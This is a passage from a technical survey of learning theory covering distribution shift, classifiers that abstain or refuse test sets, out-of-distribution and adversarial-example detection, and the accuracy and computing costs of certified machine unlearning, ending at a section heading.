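Data can rarely show whether covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues explain that if there are many more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the training sample and the sample from $Q$. When no input occurs in both, any labels are consistent with covariate shift, so even labelled examples from $Q$ would not refute it. Density ratios are also hard to check. Ben-David reports that learning them for individual inputs may require unrealistically large samples from $Q$.

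The Wasserstein assumption has similar problems. Unlabelled inputs can help estimate how far the inputs have moved, but they cannot show that the labels stayed the same. Even the distance is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Few photographs, for example, have a close match in another sample, so two samples from the same distribution can appear far apart. Kumar and colleagues add that fixed distance functions may not suit more complicated changes, such as those in weather, facial expressions or users' preferences.

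Most of these assumptions become unnecessary if a model's owner can obtain labels from $Q$. With 1,000 randomly chosen labelled inputs, the measured error of a fixed classifier is within 4.3 percentage points of its true error under $Q$ with 95% confidence, regardless of how $P$ and $Q$ are related. The estimate applies only to the distribution the inputs came from, so the owner has to collect new labels whenever $Q$ changes.

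## Learners that may abstain or refuse

In the example with two labelling rules, no learner that must answer every input can guarantee an error rate below 15%. A learner that may abstain can answer inputs below 1, where the rules agree, and reject all inputs above 1. It then makes no errors but leaves 30% of new inputs unanswered.

### Abstaining on single inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a guarantee for any $P$ and $Q$, if the same rule from a known class labels both. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and produces a classifier that may reject inputs. The guarantee limits the share of $Q$ that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of $P$ that it rejects.

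Rejections are limited under $P$, even though the classifier will be used on $Q$, because $Q$ may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs, and then the learner should reject nearly all of them. The rejection rate under $Q$ is at most the rate under $P$ plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 30% in the example.

The learner also has to see the new inputs before it decides which to reject. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one input in a thousand. An adversary who finds one such input can submit slight variations of it until they make up half the test set. Each variation looks normal on its own, so the learner can detect the attack only by noticing how many similar inputs there are.

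The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits an ordinary classifier $h$ to the training data. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees on more than a fraction η of the test inputs. Both classifiers fit the training data equally well, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists, which takes fewer than 1/η rounds.

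Suppose the possible rules answer "red" inside some interval of the number line and "blue" outside it. There are 1,000 training inputs between 0 and 1, all of them blue, so $h$ always answers "blue". Of 1,000 test inputs, 650 resemble the training data, 300 lie between 1 and 2, and an adversary has placed 50 in the gap between two neighbouring training inputs. With η = 2%, Rejectron rejects the region above 1, then the gap containing those 50 inputs, and then stops because no other gap contains more than 20 test inputs. If the correct rule has a red interval, it must lie within a single gap, so $h$ makes at most 20 errors on the test inputs it still answers. The rejected regions contain about 0.1% of $P$.

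The general proof is similar. The correct rule is itself a possible rival, so the search cannot end while $h$ is wrong on more than a share η of the remaining test inputs. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and for a class of small VC dimension $v$ this means that it rarely rejects fresh inputs from $P$ either. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, and with probability $1-\delta$, it rejects at most a share

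$$\eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

of $P$ and errs on at most $2\eta^*$ of $Q$. For intervals, $v$ is 2, and a million examples give about 1.5% rejections and 3% errors. An adversary with unlimited computing power who knows $h$ can do little better, because a nearly identical bound holds for test sets chosen in this way.

Ordinary learning has an error of order $v/n$ up to logarithms, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{v/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square-root rate is unavoidable for some classes. Rare inputs can cause this rate. Suppose 1,000 rare inputs each have probability one in a million under $P$, exactly one of them is red, and $Q$ is spread evenly over them. After a million training examples, about 370 of the rare inputs have not appeared. If the red one is among them, answering "blue" everywhere gives an error of 0.1% under $Q$.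 Rejecting all 370 avoids this error but rejects 0.037% of $P$. Averaged over which input is red, the error under $Q$ plus the rejection rate under $P$ is about 0.037% for either option, whereas the error of "always blue" under $P$ is only one in a million.

Noise weakens the guarantees a learner can give. If the best rule in the class has 2% error on both $P$ and $Q$, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates both stay below 5%.

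### Which learning problem this reduces to

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best classifier in a class even when none fits the data perfectly, which is computationally hard for many classes. Kalai and Kanade show that a weaker subroutine, a *reliable* learner, is enough. A reliable learner must avoid nearly all false positives while missing only slightly more positives than the best classifier in the class that has no false positives. It must also do the same with the two labels exchanged.

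The Slice-and-Dice algorithm splits the inputs by whether a trained classifier labels them red or blue. Within each group, it uses the reliable learner to find regions that contain many test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects them. Conversely, a learner that may abstain can be used for reliable learning. Given noisy data, it takes the negative examples as training data and the positive ones as unlabelled test inputs. Answering "positive" wherever the resulting classifier rejects or answers "positive" then gives a reliable classifier. Efficient learning with abstention and efficient reliable learning are therefore equivalent.

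This equivalence is evidence that even very simple rules are hard to learn with abstention. Conjunctions, such as "bits 3 and 7 are both 1", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. A DNF formula joins several conjunctions with "or". If it has $s$ conjunctions, none of them has false positives, and at least one covers at least $1/s$ of the positives. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find one that does nearly as well, and boosting, a standard method, could combine many such weak rules into an accurate classifier. An efficient learner for conjunctions with abstention would therefore make it possible to learn DNF formulas efficiently, a problem that Valiant posed in 1984 and that remains open.

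Parities are easier because the labels of the training inputs determine the label of any bitwise sum of them. For example, if 110 is labeled odd and 011 is labeled even, then their sum, 101, must be odd. The learner can answer on every such sum and reject all other inputs. Learning parities with noise is believed to be hard, so learning with abstention appears to be easier than learning with arbitrary noise.

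### Refusing a whole test set

A learner can also refuse an entire test set. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, fix the distribution of the training inputs, for example as a standard Gaussian, and assume nothing about $Q$. The learner either refuses or accepts and outputs a classifier, and with high probability:

- if it accepts, the classifier's error under $Q$ is at most η;
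- if $Q$ has the same inputs as $P$, it accepts.

The learner may refuse the whole test set whenever the training and test distributions differ. Any learner that can abstain on single inputs also yields one that can refuse whole test sets, but researchers found efficient algorithms for the latter first.

Testing directly whether $P$ and $Q$ are equal takes far too much data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) recall in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that even checking whether strings of $n$ bits are uniformly random, as measured by total variation, takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. The learner therefore checks only properties of $Q$ that affect the classifiers in its class.

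The moment-matching test compares averages of products of features under $Q$ with their values under a standard Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian feature $x$, the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$ are 0, 1 and 3. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million such averages up to degree 4, and the number grows roughly as $d^k$ for $d$ features and degree $k$. If any average is too far from its Gaussian value, the learner refuses. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

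This works for every class whose rules can be sandwiched at every point between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared gap under $P$. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small under $Q$, and a polynomial that fits the labels well under $P$ also fits them well under $Q$.

Klivans and colleagues found a faster method for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat decision boundary). If the boundary passes through the origin, the learner can estimate its direction closely from training data. In two dimensions, knowing the direction to within one degree either way leaves the labels of about 1% of Gaussian inputs uncertain. The learner checks that few test inputs fall in this region, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

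A boundary six standard deviations from the origin is harder to find, because only about one training input in a billion lies beyond it, so the training data don't reveal its direction. But if the average of $x^4$ is 3 in every direction under $Q$, at most $3/6^4$, or 0.23%, of test inputs can lie beyond the boundary, so the learner can safely answer "blue" everywhere. Combining the two methods takes time $d^{O(\log(1/\eta))}$, compared with roughly $d^{1/\eta^2}$ for moment matching alone.

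### What refusal cannot fix

Some richer classes need exponentially many samples. A function of $d$ bits is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Klivans and colleagues prove that for errors of at most 10%, a learner for monotone functions needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test inputs once $d$ is large enough. The same bound holds for convex sets under Gaussian inputs. Ordinary learning takes only about $2^{\sqrt d}$ time for both classes.

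To see why, suppose $Q$ is uniform over a hidden set of random inputs, large enough that the learner's sample contains no repeats. The sample then looks just like one from $P$, so the learner has to accept. In high dimensions, one random input can almost never be turned into another by only changing zeros to ones. A monotone function can therefore label the hidden set in any way, and the training data give almost no information about these labels.

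Refusal also gives no protection when only the labels change. If $Q$ has the same inputs as $P$ but every label is reversed, the learner must accept and will be wrong almost everywhere. Klivans and colleagues use this case to prove that the guaranteed error must grow in proportion to λ, the combined error on $P$ and $Q$ of the best single classifier.

Computational limits also apply to *statistical query* algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Moment matching and many forms of gradient descent work this way. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) shows that these algorithms need roughly $d^{\log(1/\eta)}$ time for a single halfspace if one label may be very rare. For the intersection of two halfspaces, the bound holds even if both labels are common. In the proof, $Q$ puts some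 inputs far from the origin along one hidden direction, while every moment up to a high degree still matches. A learner has to detect this, but finding the direction from averages takes many very precise queries.

Both bounds apply only when the target error is below about $1/d^4$. They also do not rule out methods that use individual examples, such as solving linear equations, which can find a noiseless parity quickly when statistical queries cannot.

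### Tolerating small shifts

A learner that uses moment matching can refuse a test set because of a negligible shift. If one input in a million has a feature equal to 1,000, the average of $x^2$ rises from 1 to 2. The learner then refuses the whole set, although that input could have raised the error by at most one in a million. An adversary who controls a single input could therefore prevent everyone else from getting an answer.

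*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces moment matching with a one-sided test. The test requires only that no squared low-degree polynomial have a much larger average under $Q$ than under $P$. If one does, the region where it is very large consists almost entirely of outliers, so the algorithm removes that region and tests again. In the example, it would discard the extreme input and keep the rest. The learner accepts whenever the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most a small constant times η.

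The same filter gives a learner that can abstain on individual inputs. With Gaussian training inputs and no label noise, this learner learns halfspaces in time $d^{O(\log(1/\eta))}$, whereas earlier algorithms took time exponential in a power of $d$. The hardness result for conjunctions concerns learners that must handle every training distribution, so it does not rule this out.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) relaxed the condition on the sandwiching polynomials, requiring only the average gap to be small, not the average squared gap. For DNF formulas of size $s$ on uniformly random bits, this reduces the running time from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ at a constant error and rejection rate. Like Slice-and-Dice, the new filter treats inputs that the trained classifier labels red separately from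 those it labels blue.

A July paper by Bun and colleagues bounds the number of samples needed to check whether any function in a given class has a different average under $Q$ than under a known distribution. The bounds depend on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels on a sample. If this fit becomes poor at a sample size of roughly $m$, about $m$ samples are enough and at least about $\sqrt m$ are necessary.

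Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, then used this result to give similar bounds for learners that may refuse a test set when labels are noisy. The paper also proposes a stricter condition for accepting. For every classifier $f$ in the class, the learner's output $h$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)] \le \text{err}_P(f) + \eta.$$

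Checking this requires no labels from $Q$. When applied to the best joint classifier, it guarantees an error of at most λ + η under $Q$. If that classifier has 5% error on each distribution and no classifier in the class does better on $P$, the new bound is 10% plus η, compared with 15% plus η under the earlier definition.

Known hardness results also carry over to learners that meet the stricter condition. A learner that meets it to within $\eta$ can be converted into an ordinary learner for noisy data whose error is within about $\sqrt\eta$ of the best possible. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error takes time $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ with statistical queries. Setting $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt\eta$ gives a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(1/\eta)}$ for meeting the stricter condition. The best known algorithm takes time about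 $d^{1/\eta^2}$.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rejectron may answer on an unfamiliar input if every rule that fits the training data agrees on its label. Out-of-distribution detection is stricter because the detector must flag every input from an unknown class, usually without having seen examples of that class. For instance, a classifier of cats and dogs should flag a picture of a wolf.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which continues work the group began in 2022, gives a necessary condition for learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs and proves that this is impossible in several settings. The simplest obstacle is overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If the same picture could show either a dog, which is in-distribution, or a wolf, which is not, any decision about it is wrong in one of the two cases.

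Detection can fail even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. Suppose a trillion possible inputs are split evenly between known and unknown, in no discernible pattern. After a million training examples, nearly every fresh known input is still new to the detector, so it cannot tell known inputs from unknown ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that some cases without overlap remain unlearnable even if the required number of examples may depend on the distributions. In other cases, allowing this dependence makes detection possible. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

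### Detecting small perturbations

A detector is robust at an input $x$ for a perturbation budget $r$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within $r$ of $x$. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any such detector yields a classifier that is robust at $x$ for a budget of $r/2$, even though the detector can reject perturbed inputs without recovering their correct labels.

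If the detector labels the altered input, the classifier returns that label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $r/2$ of the altered input for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within $r/2 + r/2 = r$ of $x$, so its label is correct.

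The points B and D, which are 2.27 apart, show the factor of two. No classifier can be robust at both once the budget passes 1.14. A detector that answers only at the exact training points and rejects everything else is robust for every budget below 2.27. (It is useless on new data, of course.)

For a neural network, the search can be as hard as the verification problems described earlier, so the reduction does not give a practical classifier. But it needs no extra training data, so information-theoretic limits on classifiers, including the larger number of examples that robust learning can require, also apply to detectors at twice the budget. Computational hardness results do not extend to detectors through this reduction, because an efficient detector would imply only a slow classifier.

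Tramèr uses the reduction to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

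In reverse, a classifier robust at $r/2$ can be converted efficiently into a detector robust at $r$ if the classifier comes with certificates. The detector answers only where it can certify a radius of $r/2$. If it answers on both an original input and an altered version within distance $r$, their midpoint lies in both certified regions, so the two labels agree. As a detector, Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would be robust on 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 72/255, compared with a certified accuracy of 68.6% as a classifier. But it would reject the 11% of unaltered images that it classifies correctly but cannot certify at 36/255.

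### Who bears the cost of rejected inputs

A rejection is useful if someone can act on it, for example by passing a scan to a doctor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a model trained on lung scans from before 2019, which could miss signs of COVID-19. A sudden cluster of rejected scans might help reveal a new disease. If nobody can review the rejected inputs, a rejection may do as much harm as a wrong answer.

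*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes earlier work that weighs errors against abstentions by assigning a fixed penalty to each abstention. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. But under an arbitrary shift, nobody can calculate that chance without labels from $Q$.

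The guarantees protect people whose data resemble the training data, since the classifier rarely rejects their inputs, but it may reject everyone else's every time. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this can harm groups missing from the training data, and that the option to abstain may give designers an excuse not to collect better data. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its developers trained it on light-skinned ones. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

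## What unlearning costs in accuracy and computing time

Retraining from scratch on the retain set always unlearns exactly, so limits on unlearning concern its cost. An owner who wants to avoid retraining usually has to add noise that hides the forget set's remaining effect on the old model, and noise reduces accuracy. (Storing data for later requests is a further cost, with limits of its own.)

### Deletion capacity

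The deletion capacity of a method is the largest number of examples it can unlearn before its error or computing time exceeds a set limit. Sekhari and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with a limit on error. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, added a version with a limit on computing time. Neither limit means much without the other, because an owner with unlimited time can retrain, and a model that ignores its training data has nothing to unlearn. Allouah and colleagues count training time as well as unlearning time, because otherwise an owner could train a model in advance for every possible forget set and then unlearn by looking up the right one.

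Error here means *excess error*, the model's average loss on new data minus the lowest average loss that any choice of parameters achieves. Most theorems assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its graph over the parameters is a bowl whose curvature always lies between two positive numbers. The bowl has a single lowest point, the optimum. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and it is high when the bowl is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

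If each example has limited influence on the parameters, deleting $m$ of $n$ examples moves the optimum by at most a constant times $m/n$. Methods differ in how much of this distance they mask with noise. Masking a distance $s$ with Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation proportional to $s$ in each of the model's $d$ parameters, so the length of the noise vector grows like $s\sqrt d$.

A company that trains with differential privacy and then ignores deletion requests must add enough noise to hide the whole distance between the original model and one retrained without the deleted data. For $m$ deletions from $n$ training examples and a model with $d$ parameters, that noise has a length of about $\sqrt d\,m/n$, so at a fixed error the company can handle only about $n/d^{1/2}$ deletions. The method of Sekhari and colleagues first takes one Newton step towards the new optimum. This reduces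 the remaining distance to about $(m/n)^2$ and raises the capacity to about $n/d^{1/4}$. Allouah and colleagues start from the old model and keep optimizing on the retain set until the remaining distance is as small as they like. Their capacity is about $n\sqrt\alpha$ for a permitted excess error of $\alpha$, regardless of $d$. For a model with 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the first method can delete 1% of the data, the second 10%, and the third a share that depends only on the permitted error.

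The number of parameters still affects the computing time, because each step of gradient descent takes time proportional to $nd$. Each step also shrinks the distance to the optimum by a constant factor, so the number of steps depends on $d$ only through a logarithm. If training starts at a distance $D$ from the optimum, then up to constants

$$\text{training takes } nd\,\log\frac{dD^2}{\alpha\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and unlearning takes } nd\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\Big(\frac mn\Big)^2\Big).$$

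With 1,000 parameters, α = 0.01, ε = 1 and $D$ = 10, deleting 1% of the examples takes about a seventh of the time needed to retrain, and deleting 10% takes a little under half of that retraining time.

### The lowest possible error

Regehr and colleagues determine the lowest excess error that any (ε, δ)-unlearning method can guarantee, even with unlimited time and storage. For up to $m$ deletions it is of order

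$$\frac1n + \Big(\frac mn\Big)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having only $n$ examples, and the second is the error that unlearning adds. For estimating the mean of points in a ball, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. For other smooth, strongly convex losses, they can also differ by a factor of the condition number.

The factor $(m/n)^2$ appears because the bound covers the worst choice of forget set, and the people who withdraw may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have an illness, and those 1,000 withdraw. The illness rate estimated from the retain set is then 0 instead of 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. If 1,000 random people withdrew instead, the estimate would hardly change.

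The table compares the rates for $n$ = 10,000, $m$ = 1,000 and $d$ = 10, ignoring constants. All methods in it have δ = 0, which requires a kind of noise whose length grows like $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

| Method | Excess error | At ε = 1 | At ε = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | $\frac1n + \frac{d^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2n^2}$ | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| One Newton step | $\frac1n + \frac{m^2}{n^2} + \frac{d^2m^4}{\varepsilon^2n^4}$ | 0.020 | 0.010 |
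| Retraining | $\frac1n + \frac{m^2}{n^2}$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Best possible | $\frac1n + \frac{m^2}{n^2}e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}$ | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

At ε = 1, the best possible error is 0.0086 and retraining gives 0.0101, a difference too small to matter when the constants are unknown. At ε = 36, the best possible error is about 80 times lower than retraining's, but an outcome that would occur once in four quadrillion retraining runs could then occur every time after unlearning. The exponential factor stays close to 1 until ε is of order $d$. So unless a model has only a few parameters, retraining is as accurate as any method can be, up to constants and the condition number, at every ε that gives meaningful protection.

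At large ε the guarantee requires little, as the method with the lower error shows. It computes both the old optimum and the retrained one, and nearly always returns a random point from a small ball around the old optimum. Occasionally it returns a point from a larger ball around the retrained optimum, wide enough to contain every possible position of the old optimum. When the method trains on the retain set alone, it follows the same procedure, but the small ball is also around the retrained optimum. That training could therefore also have produced a model near the old optimum, though this is very unlikely. At ε = 36 in the example, only about one run in 160,000 uses the larger ball. In all other runs, someone who requests a deletion gets a model close to one trained with their data. The method doesn't save computing time, because it has to find both optima.

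### Why no method can do better

The proof of the lower bound is a packing argument in which deletion makes many datasets identical. In the example, let each data point equal a fixed vector $v$ with probability 2% and zero otherwise, where $v$ has a length between ½ and 1. The mean is then $0.02v$. About 200 of the 10,000 points equal $v$, and the chance that more than 1,000 do is less than $2^{-1000}$. A request for 1,000 deletions can therefore almost always remove every copy of $v$, along with some zeros, which leaves 9,000 zeros whatever $v$ was.

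The guarantee now requires the unlearned model to have nearly the same distribution for every $v$, namely the distribution that the method produces from 9,000 zeros and an empty request. But an accurate method, which may look at the deleted points, has to output something close to $0.02v$. In $d$ dimensions there is room for about $(0.02/s)^d$ such answers at least $s$ apart. The common distribution must give each of them a probability of at least about $e^{-\varepsilon}$, and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Hence

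$$\Big(\frac{0.02}{s}\Big)^d e^{-\varepsilon} \lesssim 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s^2 \gtrsim 0.02^2\, e^{-2\varepsilon/d}.$$

Since 0.02 is $m/(5n)$, this is the second term of the bound, with $d$ in place of $d+2$. The extra 2 arises because the method must also be accurate when the original dataset contains only the 9,000 zeros, so it can rarely output anything far from zero.

Earlier papers required accuracy only after a deletion. Regehr and colleagues show that under this weaker requirement, a method can reach the slightly lower rate with $2\varepsilon/d$ in the exponent. The method deliberately adds noise to models trained on smaller datasets when no deletion has been requested, which makes those models easier to imitate. They consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning and recommend the stricter requirement.

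Allowing a positive δ hardly changes the proof. It lowers the required probability of each answer from about $0.75\,e^{-\varepsilon}$ to $(0.75-\delta)\,e^{-\varepsilon}$, so even a δ of 1/5 affects only the constant. In differential privacy, however, a positive δ greatly improves accuracy on many tasks. The differential privacy guarantee covers one example at a time, and a packing proof has to apply it repeatedly to cover many examples, which multiplies δ until the bound becomes useless. An unlearning guarantee covers the whole forget set at once, so δ enters only once.

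Regehr and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2025 analysis by Allouah and colleagues of how well unlearned models perform on new data. The proof assumed that the average loss on new data has zero slope at the optimum for the training data, which is usually false because the two losses have different optima. A corrected proof gives the method the same rate as retraining, so the capacity still does not depend on $d$. Allouah and colleagues have since published their own correction.

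### When the forget set differs from the rest

These results assume a limit on how hard one example can pull. Without such a limit, a single example can move the optimum arbitrarily far. Let the model be the average of $n$ numbers, and let $n-1$ of them have the average $a$. If the last number is $a + ns$, the overall average is

$$\frac{(n-1)a + a + ns}{n} = a + s,$$

and $s$ can be as large as we like. For example, 999 numbers with an average of 5 and one number equal to 1,000,005 have an overall average of 1,005.

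Starting from the old model can then take longer than retraining. In the example, the old model is 1,000 away from the right answer, whereas a fresh start at zero is only 5 away. If every step of an optimizer halves the distance, getting within 0.001 takes 20 steps from the old model and 13 from zero. (For an average, the owner could simply subtract the deleted number, but most models have no such formula.)

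The extreme example may be an innocent error, or someone may have planted it. Allouah and colleagues cite Marchant and colleagues (2022) on slow-down attacks, in which a contributor supplies data that make later deletions take so much computation that the owner has to retrain the model. The attacker aims to exhaust the owner's computing resources, as in other denial-of-service attacks.

As a defence, Allouah and colleagues propose training with trimmed gradients. An example's gradient measures how the loss on that example changes with each parameter. At every step, the algorithm sorts the examples' gradient values for each parameter, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of deletions the owner wants to prepare for. The trained model then lies close to the optimum for the retain set, however extreme the forget set is. Unlearning time depends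 instead on how much the retained examples' gradients differ at that optimum. If one model fits all the retained examples perfectly, these gradients are all zero.

In a linear regression with 100 features and 1,000 examples, Allouah and colleagues added 1,000 to the labels of 1, 100 or 450 examples and then unlearned those examples. Unlearning took up to ten times as long after ordinary training as after trimmed training. They found the same pattern in house-price data from 16,512 Californian districts.

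The owner has to choose $f$ before training, and the theorem requires every example's loss to be strongly convex. The share of data that the owner can delete under the theorem shrinks as the condition number grows and never exceeds a third, so the theorem does not cover the experiment with 450 deletions. Another drawback is that unusual examples have less influence on the model in use, even before anyone requests a deletion, and some of them may be correct data from small groups.

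### Correcting a bias and removing a whole distribution

An unusual forget set also reduces accuracy when the owner can no longer consult the whole retain set. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, study regression with squared loss. The owner has the old parameters, the forget set and a random sample of $k$ of the $N$ retained examples. Let $w$ be the forget set's share of the data, and let $g$ be the distance between the parameters that best fit the forget data and those that best fit the retained data. The smallest error that any method can guarantee, measured as a distance from the latter parameters, is of order

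$$\sqrt{\frac dN} + \min(wg,\,1)\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

The first term is the error of retraining. With 100 parameters, a million retained examples, a sample of 10,000, $w$ = 0.1 and $g$ = 1, each term is 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Keeping the old model or fitting a new one to the sample alone would each give an error of about 0.1. As long as $wg$ is at most 1, a simple correction achieves the optimal rate. It uses the gradient on the forget set and the curvature on the sample, but not the sample's labels. The aim is to correct a bias, so the result doesn't guarantee that the corrected model would be hard to tell from a retrained one.

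Sometimes the owner wants to remove a whole category of data, such as toxic language, and the forget set is only a sample of it. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, analyse which examples to delete so that the remaining data are far from an unwanted distribution and close to a wanted one. Suppose these two distributions are Gaussians of the same shape with centres a distance Δ apart. Deleting all the unwanted data leaves a distribution at distance Δ from the unwanted centre. An edited distribution can be as far as Δ + $p$ from the unwanted centre, but only if it also moves a distance $p$ from the wanted centre.

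When deleting every unwanted example would take too much computation, it matters which ones the owner deletes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wanted and 1,000 unwanted numbers, with means three standard deviations apart. If the owner deletes 900 unwanted numbers at random, the mean of the remaining data is about 0.27 standard deviations from the wanted mean. Deleting the 900 farthest from the wanted mean reduces this distance to about 0.11. Pandey and Kulkarni prove that selective deletion has an advantage over random deletion for one-dimensional Gaussians that are far apart. Their results help an owner choose a forget set, but the owner still has to remove its effect from the trained model.

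### The limits of a Newton step

A Newton step approximates the loss around the old model with a quadratic function and moves to that function's minimum. This gives the new optimum exactly when the loss is squared error. For other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses the optimum by an amount that grows with the square of the step's length.

In high dimensions, even a tiny miss requires a lot of noise. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, study models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. They add a noise vector $b$ whose density is proportional to $e^{-C\|b\|}$. Hiding a miss of length $s$ at privacy level ε requires $C = \varepsilon/s$, and the noise then has an average length of

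$$\frac dC = \frac{d\,s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the noise is 10,000 times as long as the miss. For models such as logistic regression with a strongly convex penalty on large parameters, Zou and colleagues show that this makes one Newton step unreliable even for a single deletion. A second step starts much closer to the optimum and misses by far less, so two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions. The method needs more steps if the number of deletions grows with the dataset. In their experiments, retraining by Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps, so stopping after one or two saves roughly 50% to 90% of the computation. Their guarantee covers nearly all datasets instead of every possible one, because the worst-case bounds in earlier definitions can be very large or infinite.

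Non-random deletions cause a similar problem. Requests often come in clusters, for example from one country or about one topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that such requests change the distribution of the retain set so much that a single Newton step becomes inaccurate. The provable bound on the error also becomes very loose, so the method has to add far more noise than the actual error would require. They propose taking several shorter Newton steps instead, each within a trust region, a ball around the current model in which a quadratic function approximates the loss well. If a step reduces the loss much less than predicted, the algorithm rejects it and shrinks the ball.

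### Neural networks

Most of these theorems require strong convexity, and the others require at least a unique optimum. The basic guarantee of Allouah and colleagues requires a unique optimum but not strong convexity, so it also covers some non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis. Their proof relies on the unlearned and retrained models both approaching that optimum, so that a little noise can hide the small distance between them. A neural network has many optima, and two training runs can end with very different parameters that work equally well, so the unlearned and retrained models may not approach the same point.

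One way around this is to make no assumptions about the loss. Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune the old model on the retain set while adding noise, so that the influence of the starting point fades. Newton methods instead add a damping term that makes the loss strongly convex near the old model. Guo and Cao assume that the damped loss is strongly convex throughout the region their algorithm explores, and they suggest estimating the largest curvature there from a few measurements. If the true curvature is higher than the estimate, the noise may be too weak to guarantee the stated ε.

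They tested their method on image classifiers with three layers, using deliberately biased deletions. For comparison, they ran the single Newton step that Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020 for linear models, and a damped version that Binchi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for neural networks:

| Images | Method | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after unlearning | Loss in points |
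|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One Newton step | 96.3% | 92.4% | 3.9 |
| MNIST | One damped Newton step | 96.8% | 92.6% | 4.2 |
| MNIST | Trust region | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | One damped Newton step | 78.4% | 69.2% | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trust region | 76.8% | 73.6% | 3.2 |

The trust region cuts the accuracy loss to about a third. Guo and Cao note that the retrained models differ somewhat between methods, which may account for part of the improvement. These accuracies don't show whether any trace of the forget set remains, which would have to be checked by an audit. The networks are also very small by current standards, and even after full retraining, the CIFAR-10 models classify fewer than 80% of images correctly.

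## How much stored information unlearning needs

Most of the unlearning methods above use the retained examples or statistics computed from them. A forget-only unlearner receives only the trained model and the forget set. Many practical methods for language models work this way because reprocessing the retained data would take too long.

The model may not contain enough information for unlearning. Suppose a training algorithm learns a cut-off on a line by returning the leftmost positive example. One dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the model "3". If the contributor of the example at 3 withdraws, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A forget-only unlearner receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot reliably produce both answers.

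### Datasets that collide before deletion

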